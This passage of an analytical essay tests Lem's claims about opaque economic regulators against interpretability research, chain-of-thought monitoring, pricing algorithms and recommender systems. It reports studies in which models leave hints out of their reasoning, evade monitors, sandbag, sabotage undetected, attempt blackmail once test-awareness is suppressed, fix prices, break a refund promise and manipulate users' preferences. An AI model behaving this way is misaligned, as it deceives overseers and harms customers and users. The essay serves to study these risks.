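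Lem's economic ruler has a much longer list of duties. It must enforce labour law, keep competition fair, reduce unemployment and protect the standard of living, all through the machines that run individual firms. Each new goal makes more differences between situations matter, unless the ruler simplifies the society instead. People also react to whatever rule it follows, so a description that is accurate this year may fail the next. The endnote about the clock allows for such systems, since it says that many variables in a complex machine such as the brain affect the result and cannot be left out. Society may well be like that when a regulator has so many goals, but Lem does not argue for this claim about society and the goals people set when he concludes that no one can know the machine's algorithm.

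### Von Neumann and Hayek

Lem could have found better support in von Neumann's 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown a few years earlier that a network of idealised nerve cells can do anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. Von Neumann asked whether a complete description is always possible in practice. A person can explain how to recognise a triangle, but would find it far harder to describe every way one shape can resemble another. He thought it possible that the wiring of the visual part of the brain was itself the simplest description of the ability to recognise such resemblances. Beyond a certain level of complexity, building an object might be easier than fully describing what it does.

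Von Neumann's idea is close to the premise Lem is missing, and it fits the four-gigabyte table, which has no description much shorter than itself. But von Neumann offered it only as a possibility, and it concerns complete descriptions. People know a good deal about eyesight without a complete description of it, for instance that a drawing in perspective appears to have depth and that a moving object draws attention.

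In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies. If the objects have thirty yes-or-no properties, a machine that sorts them by all thirty must distinguish 2^30 combinations, and it needs further parts to do the sorting. Hayek concluded that a human brain could never explain itself, or anything equally complex, in full detail. If the economic ruler were more complex than a brain, no single person could fully explain it.

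The argument applies only to the properties that the classifier uses. A machine that sorts coins by diameter is much simpler than the arrangement of atoms in a coin. Hayek similarly thought that people could understand the principle on which a very complex system works even when they could not follow all its details. A regulator's builders might then know what kinds of thing it responds to and what it tends to do. That may be enough for them to reject a bad design, but not to foresee each decision.

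Hayek's limit also applies to one brain at a time. Lem says that a society jointly understands all its present devices, but he does not explain why it could not understand the economic ruler in the same way. A thousand engineers might jointly understand a machine that is too complex for any one of them to understand alone.

Whether they could depends on how the machine's parts are connected. In the example of the box with eight switches and one lamp, two people who know the rule might each see four of the switches. If the lamp comes on whenever an odd number of switches are on, one person only has to tell the other whether an odd or even number of his four are on. If the rule is picked at random from all possible rules, he will almost always have to report the exact position of all four. Engineers can divide up the design of an aircraft because the people who design the wings need only a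 few figures about the engines. The American social scientist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems are like this, since stable parts make it much easier for a large system to form.

Hayek is better known for pointing out that a market uses knowledge that no single person has. But buyers and sellers can do this without any of them knowing why a price has risen, so using knowledge jointly doesn't require joint understanding. Joint understanding requires somebody who can put the parts of the system back together, which is easiest when the builders have kept the connections between them few and simple. A builder who follows Lem's advice and cares only about results has no particular reason to keep them that way.

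## How well trained AI systems can be understood in 2026

Large language models are the clearest present case of machines that engineers built mainly for their results. People train them instead of designing them part by part, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, admitted in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. We can use these models to test two of Lem's claims about black boxes, though they don't run an economy. He held that nobody, including the designer, would know such a machine's inner states, and that people could not question it at every stage of a decision and expect it to answer.

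A model's owner can read every number inside it, so the first claim is interesting only if it is about what those numbers mean. Interpretability research studies this by trying to explain a trained system's behaviour from its internal workings.

### From numbers to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

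A single number in the list usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so reading the list one number at a time, by checking which texts make each number large, mostly fails. Researchers instead look for patterns across the whole list, and they call a pattern a feature if it stands for something recognisable, such as Texas. A model can have far more features than its list has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

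To find the features, researchers train a second, simpler network on the first one's activity. It has to rebuild each list of numbers *x* from a large dictionary of patterns *d*:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *f* is the strength of one feature. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many features at once, so most of the strengths end up at zero. A person or another language model then names a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess, and some features never get a convincing one.

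A list of active features does not show which of them produced the answer. To trace that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced part of every layer with a dictionary of this kind, which they had trained to give the same output as the part it replaced. For one prompt at a time, they also held fixed the model's choice of which earlier words to draw on. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

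contribution of A to B = strength of A × weight of the connection from A to B

Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5. It then contributes 2 to the "say Austin" feature's input. If everything else contributes 1, Texas accounts for two thirds of that input. The researchers calculate these contributions for every pair of features, drop the small ones and draw the rest as an attribution graph that runs from the prompt to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so they still have to weaken or strengthen a feature in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

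### Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and features about capitals to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. It had therefore used the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin.

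The method has severe limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are mostly successes. Their graphs don't explain why the model drew on some words and ignored others, because the method holds that choice fixed. Some of the model's activity matches no feature and appears in the graphs as unexplained error. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the best replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues trained picked the same next token as the original only about half the time.

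### Reading the words a model is ready to say

A year later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a cheaper approach, which they call the Jacobian lens. They nudge the activity at a middle layer very slightly and calculate how the nudge changes the activity at the final layer, for the current token and for all later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

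*J* = average of ∂(final activity, now or later) / ∂(activity at this layer)

To read the model in the middle of a task, they multiply its current activity by *J*, apply the model's final calculation and rank the vocabulary by score. The highest-ranked words are those that this activity generally makes the model more likely to say. The averaging removes effects peculiar to any one text.

Most of their tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate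 (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later layers.

These word patterns never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity, but some abilities depend on them. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each token, the model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the most severe version of the test, its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero.

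The lens can show only what fits in a single token. Its output is a ranked list of separate words, so someone who reads "spider", "legs" and "eight" cannot tell how the model connects them. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues also cannot predict whether a given task will use these patterns, and they do not think that monitoring them is enough to catch a misbehaving model.

Anthropic invited outsiders to comment, and their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In it, Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, as he says basically every existing technique does. He also distinguishes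 finding a model's variables, which the lens does, from finding its algorithm. For example, the lens shows that the model has reached 42 on the way to 49, but reveals little about how it multiplied.

Lem's first claim was therefore too strong. People can identify some of these machines' inner states and change them, and in the trials on two-step questions the changes had the intended effect more than half the time. But people cannot list everything that went into an ordinary answer.

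### Asking the machine for its reasons

Lem's second claim was about the social consequences of a machine's actions, which he conceded a human manager often cannot foresee either. Anyone can now ask a language model why it did something and get a fluent reply, but this does not refute him, because a model that reported its own reasoning perfectly could still be wrong about how its decision would affect a town.

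A model's report about its own reasoning may also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two were combined to give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, the explanation it generated was the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in their part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, compare such replies to the fictitious explanations people often give of their own behaviour. Lem had made the same point about people, calling introspection "highly fallible".

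An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests how the mismatch can arise. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, and the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. They then altered the number patterns so that anything in the forties became the corresponding number in the sixties. The model now answered 65, but it still broke the line in the same place when it continued the passage. So the model used one copy of the line length to answer the question and another to break lines, and an inspector who asked about the length would learn nothing about the second copy.

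Models can, however, report some of their inner states with reasonable accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the pattern for each item into the small part the lens can read and the much larger remainder, and scaled both to the same strength. When they swapped the readable part for another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. But the report alone doesn't show whether those states caused the behaviour.

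### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence of how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute between one token and the next, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In the suppression test, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems when it wrote out the steps than when it answered them directly.

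But a model can leave out of its chain of thought whatever it doesn't need to write down. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. They selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent. Using a hint requires hardly any reasoning, so these figures may be a poor guide to how often a model would leave out a complicated plan.

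OpenAI later ran 13 evaluations of how well a monitor, usually another AI model, could predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. According to the blog Winsome Marketing, the researchers judged the leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read the reasoning caught much more than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

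The next large model reversed some of this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. The accompanying technical report calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

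Forkast, a trade news site, reports a related measure of how far a model can control the content of its chain of thought. Sol scored 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. The higher score makes supervision harder, though Forkast calls it an improvement, because a chain of thought that the model can shape is weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

OpenAI says in its defence that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, it takes the trend seriously and wants ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had already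 called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper they co-wrote.

### A temporary gap or a lasting limit

Some researchers expect science to overcome the opacity of these systems. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The methods now take less work. People needed hours to understand an attribution graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas the lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, though it also reveals less. Nanda found that ten short prompts were enough to build a usable version of the lens.

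Nanda also gives a reason to expect that part of any capable network will be readable. If many parts of the network use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for all of them to represent it in the same way, much as programmers agree on a standard format for data that many programs share. A shared format is useful to the network whether or not anyone reads it, so training can make a model more readable even though nobody rewards it for that. This is relevant to Lem's comparison with evolution, which he thought left the workings of the brain hidden from its owner because knowing them had no survival value.

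Nanda himself points out that the argument doesn't cover a concept that one part of the network produces and only one other part reads, because such a concept doesn't need a shared format. Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer passes through the patterns their lens can read. This would be a serious problem for a regulator that made the same kind of decision a million times a day.

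The machines also change while people study them. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, networks that pass their activity through the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a network can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which removes one of the reasons chains of thought have been informative. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow the reasoning, though they did not necessarily blame the loops for making Astra harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

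These results show that understanding can decrease as well as increase, because companies choose designs partly for efficiency. They don't show that a complete explanation is impossible, but the optimists will be right only if interpretability improves faster than the machines change, or if companies give up some efficiency for more readable designs.

### Explaining one answer and predicting the next

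Even a good explanation of one answer may not apply to the next. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the patterns for pairs of countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country or its main language. If the model always used a concept in the same way, every swap should have changed the answer to match. The answer changed this way in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The failures were partly predictable, since they were concentrated where the original pattern was weak. Some explanations do carry over. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

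Prediction is harder still when the model can detect that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an office assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, this is good evidence that the true rate in this test was below about 1.7 percent. But in 71 percent of the runs the model wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". With these suppressed, the model wrote that it was in a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 percent.

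Suppressing 28 patterns is a crude intervention that may have had other effects, and in most runs the model still refused, often because it judged blackmail wrong. But the 180 clean runs did not reliably show how it would behave once it no longer treated the situation as a test. The builders of an economic regulator would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. They could test it on past crises or in a simulated economy, and perhaps explain each decision it made there, but it would make its first decisions in a real economy under conditions that no test had reproduced.

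## The self-regulating steel mill and the choice of its goals

Even a thoroughly tested regulator would need a goal, which testing could not provide. Lem discusses the choice of goals using a real project, the cybernetic factory that Stafford Beer planned for the steel industry. Beer was English, not American as Lem says, and ran a research group at United Steel in Sheffield. Beer described his ideas in the book *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) and in "Towards the Cybernetic Factory", a talk he gave in 1960 and published in 1962. Pickering's history of British cybernetics, *The Cybernetic Brain*, quotes both at length.

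### Beer's cybernetic factory

Around 1960 there was great interest in the automatic factory, where machines would control other machines and move materials between them. Beer compared it to a dog whose spinal cord has been surgically disconnected from the higher parts of its brain. Like the dog, the factory would have reflexes but could not adapt, so a radical change in the market would kill it. He wanted to give the factory a brain that could run the company "under the evolutionary criterion of survival".

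The brain was to have three parts. The T-machine would take in figures about the factory and its surroundings, such as stocks, orders and finances, and find patterns in them. The V-machine would turn general decisions into instructions, such as to order more stock. The U-machine, between them, would search for a way of linking inputs to outputs that kept the company healthy.

Beer tried parts of this plan at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods. His team sorted the mill's data into 19 "sensations", from tons bought to tons requested. They combined these into 12 figures, six mainly about the company and six about its environment, and plotted them daily on boards in an operations room. Beer later gave Chile's government an operations room too.

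Beer did not believe that any model of a steelworks could be complete, so he corrected each forecast using the errors in earlier ones. Suppose a formula predicts that an order will take 10 hours, but recent orders have taken 20 percent longer than predicted. The corrected forecast is 12 hours. The extra two hours may reflect old machinery, tired workers or mistakes in the formula, and nobody has to find out which.

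The U-machine was to be "ultrastable", Ashby's word for a system that rearranges itself whenever an important quantity leaves its safe range, and keeps doing so until the quantity returns. Beer treated the company and its environment as two such systems, each able to veto the other's arrangements. If the mill switches to large batches and customers cancel their orders, the mill has to try another arrangement. The search ends when both systems are within their limits at the same time.

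Beer never built any of the three machines. His team simulated the T-machine with ordinary statistical methods, and the mill's human managers stood in for the U-machine, for which he had hoped to use a pond. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, he had not defined the quantity the U-machine was supposed to keep within limits. Profitability is an obvious candidate, but a mill regulated to protect profits will treat people differently from one regulated to protect output or jobs.

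### Lem's objection to the board of owners

Beer modelled the mill on a living organism, whose only measure of success is survival, if necessary by harming other organisms. Lem counters that biologists do not call a hungry predator evil, but people may well object if a steel mill "devours" its competitors. He also asks whether the mill should maximise production or profit, and what it should do if new technology makes steel unnecessary. It might survive by switching to plastics, but the theory of regulation gives no reason to choose plastics, because many different policies would let the mill survive.

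Beer answered that a board of private owners would sit above the brain and make the most general decisions, which the brain would carry out as well as possible. In his 1960 talk, he said the humans at the top would oversee many production units and decide which to promote and which to let die.

Lem replies that this only appears to remove the moral questions from the machine. If the best organisation of the mill requires fewer workers or lower wages, the machine will dismiss people or cut their pay, and these are moral decisions. The machine might refer every such choice to a human manager, including whether to bankrupt a competitor when it gets the chance, but then it would no longer regulate itself. Otherwise it acts alone and affects people's lives in ways its creators did not fully foresee. Lem imagines several corporations whose regulators, built by different designers, compete for survival.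 One regulator could bring down the national economy by doing its job so well that it bankrupts all the other corporations.

The board could take a middle course that Lem does not discuss and put a price on harm in advance. Suppose that closing the night shift would save the mill £400,000 a year and put 40 people out of work. If the board tells the machine to count each lost job as a cost of £8,000, the job losses total £320,000, which is less than the saving, so the machine closes the shift. At £12,000 each, they total £480,000 and the shift stays open. The machine refers no decision to the owners, but they have still made the moral decision by choosing the figure. I think this weakens the dilemma considerably, but only for harms that the board has thought of and can measure, and it leaves the owners to decide what other people's jobs are worth.

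### Rules that move the harm elsewhere

A legislature could also write labour law into what Lem calls the "axiomatic kernel", the rules in the machine's initial program. He thinks this would protect the mill's workers but might increase the harm to its competitors, or to steel producers in other countries.

This can happen because a rule removes some of the machine's options but doesn't change its goal. Suppose the mill must find £1 million to stay in business. Its cheapest option is to dismiss workers, followed by forcing a small supplier to accept lower prices, and then driving a foreign rival out of a market. If the law forbids the dismissals, the machine forces down the supplier's prices. If another law protects the supplier, it drives out the rival.

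Lem is right to claim only that rules *may* move the harm, because the next cheapest option could be harmless, such as insulating the furnaces. But legislators who don't understand the machine will find it hard to list its options beforehand. Lem adds that a regulator that accounted for the interests of workers and competitors would be a different device from one that only kept the mill running, and would produce less efficiently. Owners under pressure from competitors would therefore have a reason to choose the one that ignored those interests.

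### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Many companies now let software set their prices. Setting prices is a much smaller task than running a steel mill, but it offers a way to test whether machines that each serve one firm can harm other people without being told to.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known early simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each has a program that chooses one of 15 prices in every period. The competitive price is about 1.47, while a price of about 1.92 would bring the two firms the largest joint profit. Each program sees only the two prices from the period before, which can combine in 15 × 15 = 225 ways. For each combination it stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each of its own 15 prices, so its whole memory is a table of 3,375 numbers.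 It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes, and less and less often, it picks one at random. Then it updates the entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and 0.95 makes future profit count slightly less than present profit.

The programs were not instructed to cooperate and could communicate only through prices. After hundreds of thousands of periods, they typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both returned to the high price over the next few periods.

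The threat of such a response keeps prices up. In this model, with 1,000 potential customers, each firm makes about 675 over two periods at the joint-profit price. A firm that undercuts its rival makes at most 412 in the first period. If both firms then charge the competitive price in the second, it makes 223, for a total of at most 635. The higher price hurts customers. About 94 percent of them buy from one of the two firms at the competitive price, but only 73 percent do at the joint-profit price.

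This supports Lem's claim that a regulator can harm outsiders by serving its owner well. But he expected the regulators to ruin one another, and these programs learned not to. They behaved more like Beer's two systems, which adjust until both are within their limits. The customers' only veto was to stop buying. The harm also didn't depend on opacity, since anyone could print out the 3,375 numbers.

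Such programs would have more difficulty in real markets. Even at one price change a minute, half a million periods would take almost a year, and demand would change in the meantime. Collusion was also weaker with more sellers. In Calvano and colleagues' main example, the programs captured 85 percent of the possible extra profit with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues, in *Collusion by Mistake*, argue that simple programs may end up with high prices because they experiment too little. Customers pay the same whether high prices result from a mistake or a punishment strategy, but better software might correct the mistake, whereas it would probably make the punishment strategy more effective.

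The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to the authorities. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations used pricing software from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals, though this inference could be wrong in individual cases. Margins rose by about 9 percent on average at adopting stations with competitors nearby, and did not rise at those without any. Where there were just two stations, margins rose by about 28 percent if both had adopted the software (a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre) and not at all if only one had. This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station predict demand, because then a lone adopter should have gained too.

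### Language models as price-setters and shopkeepers

Language models can set prices without the hundreds of thousands of periods of practice that earlier programs required. That long training, and the risk that competitors would exploit the programs, had been practical barriers to their use, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether models without these drawbacks would also collude. In their original experiments, two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods, using a record of past results and notes they had written for themselves. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude.

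Harmless-looking phrases in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower when the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, who revised the paper in August 2026, traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about price wars and found similar results in auctions. An owner could therefore raise prices across a whole market by rewording a sentence that does not mention customers, and might never notice.

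Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to sell, and tended to specialise in different ones. Specialising can raise profits. Suppose two firms can sell two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity on sale. If they compete in both, each product sells for about 33 and each firm earns about 2,222. If each firm sells only one product, and they choose different ones, the price rises to 50 and each earns 2,500.

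In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents as business managers, reported on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines. Their instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, at $2.50 for standard items. In another run it promised a customer a refund and did not pay it. The model showed signs of having recognised the exercise as a simulation, so it might have acted differently in a real shop. Still, the case resembles Lem's regulator that performs its set task too well, because the instructions named one goal and no limits.

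Companies can already build agents for real shops. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for shopping and merchant agents that run on Claude.

### Controlling prices from outside the machine

All these agents have far less power than Lem's regulators. A pricing program cannot close a plant, and its owner can switch it off and set prices by hand. New firms can also enter a real market when prices are high, but the simulations keep the number of sellers fixed.

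Competition law can add limits without anyone having to understand the software, for example by restricting the data it uses. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop the software from using competing landlords' current private data to set rents. The agreement between the vending machines would also be an easy case if real companies made it, because price-fixing is illegal and the messages would be evidence.

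Programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating are harder to deal with, because the law in the United States and the European Union mainly forbids agreements and coordination, not high prices as such. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a seller's data for profitable price changes that its program repeatedly failed to make. In Calvano and colleagues' model, for example, a firm at the joint-profit price makes about 338 per period but could make 412 by undercutting its rival. A program that was really competing would soon take the extra profit, so an auditor could detect the problem without inspecting the program itself.

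The audit works because economists can say what a competing firm would do in the same situation. No similar standard exists for how many workers a steel mill should keep or how hard it may press a supplier. To control those outcomes by law, legislators would have to decide which ones were acceptable, and so would face the questions that Lem accused Beer of leaving to the board.

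## How an economic regulator could do harm without knowing it

Competition law and audits deal with one market at a time. Lem considers a broader remedy, the economic ruler set above every firm's regulator. It would learn from its mistakes, and he warns that it might put the country through several terrible crises in the process. His most detailed example starts after those crises, when the machine has balanced the economy.

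### The water supply and the tooth-decay drug

The machine forecasts that the population will outgrow the economy's ability to provide for it, so living standards will begin to fall, perhaps next year or in thirty years. It also receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but, taken regularly, cuts the days on which a woman can conceive from more than a hundred a year to just a few. It decides to put tiny doses in the whole country's drinking water. The plan would work only in secret, because people who knew would drink from wells and rivers. But the machine's program makes it publish every intended change, and an advisory body of human reviewers vetoes the plan.

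After a few vetoes, the machine tries less direct methods, such as encouraging late marriage or making small families better off. If these fail too, it may come across a drug that prevents tooth decay but, in Lem's story, also causes a genetic mutation. The mutated gene lowers fertility only in combination with a second one, caused by a drug that men have been taking for baldness. Both genes are recessive, so they have an effect only in someone who inherits a copy from each parent. The machine detects that use of the tooth drug is associated with lower population growth, and promotes the drug in every way it can.

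The machine reports the correlation to the advisory body, whose scientists test the drug on animals. The animals are not taking a baldness remedy, so the scientists find no effect on fertility. Lem insists that the machine is no "electronic Satan". It has not deceived the scientists, because it has information only about the correlation, not about genes or mutations.

A trial on people could easily have missed the effect as well. Suppose that each mutated gene has frequency *q*, meaning that it makes up a fraction *q* of all copies of that gene in the population. Suppose also that people inherit the two genes independently and choose their partners without regard to them. The probability of having a double dose of one mutated gene is *q*², so the probability of having a double dose of both is

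*q*² × *q*² = *q*⁴

| Frequency of each gene | People with a double dose of both | Expected cases among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 625 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 16 | 62.5 |

When each gene has a frequency of 0.1, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of including nobody with the combination. Even if it included one such person, the scientists would probably not notice, because many people have no children for other reasons. When each frequency reaches 0.5, the combination is 625 times as common.

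The same arithmetic poses a problem for the story, because the machine also has to detect the effect. Suppose it compares 15 million people from families that use the tooth drug with 15 million from families that do not, and about 20 percent of each group would be childless anyway. If the combination makes people completely infertile, then at a frequency of 0.1 it raises childlessness in the first group by 0.008 percentage points, about half the difference that chance alone would typically produce. At a frequency of 0.2, the rise is almost nine times the typical chance difference. The story therefore works if both drugs are already in wide use when the machine finds the correlation. The machine can then detect the effect in national records, although a trial of 1,000 people would probably still miss it.

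### Why trial and error does not remove the harm

Many correlations would be useless to the machine. Suppose the tooth drug had no effect on fertility, but richer families used it more and also had fewer children. Half of all families are rich, and they average 1.5 children, while poor families average 2.5. If 90 percent of rich families and 10 percent of poor families use the drug, users average 1.6 children and non-users 2.4. But if the machine gave the drug to everyone, the overall average would stay at 2, and a machine that learns from its mistakes would eventually drop the policy.

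Trial and error therefore removes correlations that do not help the machine reach its goal, but keeps those that help by doing harm. Lem's drug does lower the birth rate, so each new set of figures gives the machine a reason to promote it further. Only a bad effect on something the machine measures would count against the drug, and the machine measures nothing about genes.

Lem cites the thalidomide affair as evidence that his example is plausible. In the late 1950s doctors in many countries gave this sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of their babies had malformed limbs. The manufacturer had not properly tested the drug's effects in pregnancy. The testing in Lem's example was also inadequate, because the animals lacked the second gene.

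### Making people easier to regulate

Lem adds that after a hundred years prosperity might come with a short tail on every sixth child, or a general fall in intelligence. The tail would be an accident of no use to the machine. A fall in intelligence would be worse because, Lem thinks, it would help the machine. More intelligent people cause it more problems, so it would act to reduce their number.

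The law of requisite variety explains this. A regulator with too few responses can improve its control by acquiring more or by reducing the number of disturbances. Many disturbances come from people. Inventive people start unusual businesses and find loopholes in the rules. If people did fewer unexpected things, the same machine could keep the economy steadier.

The machine could do this without a concept of intelligence. For example, if its forecasts were more accurate in districts where schools taught less, it might direct money to schools of that kind. But Lem does not show that the regulator would gain overall. Intelligent people also repair machinery and invent things that raise living standards, which this regulator is supposed to protect. A regulator would be most likely to reduce variety if its owners judged it mainly on stability.

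The machine-learning paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a very small version of this problem. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But the researchers added a loophole that makes one number exactly zero in the next round whenever the program guesses more than 0.5 for the other.

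If each number normally has a variance of 1, a program that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A program that always guesses just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but has no error on the second, so its total is about 1.25. The worse guess on the first number lowers the total error because it makes the second number predictable.

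Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit the loophole, because that training reduces only the error in the current round. Programs often did exploit it when Krueger and colleagues kept the same task and measure of error but trained several programs at once, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. This method selects programs by their later results, so it favours those that have made later rounds easier. A government that tried several economic regulators and kept the one with the steadiest ten-year record would select in a similar way.

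Krueger and colleagues were concerned with recommender systems, which choose the news, videos or products that people see online. If its owners judge such a system by how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers who are hard to predict. In their simulation, the same selection method made users' interests drift faster and further. They had built some drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that the method can increase drift. They also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the number-guessing task but did not work well for the simulated recommender.

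In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change with what they see. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove those tastes towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. Standard measures of engagement ignore changes in taste, so a recommender could replace a user's preferences completely and still score well if the user stayed engaged. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) makes a similar point about online shops, whose systems might learn to shift customers' preferences to increase sales even if nobody intended it. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured how much such manipulation occurred in practice.

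### A chatbot update that users liked

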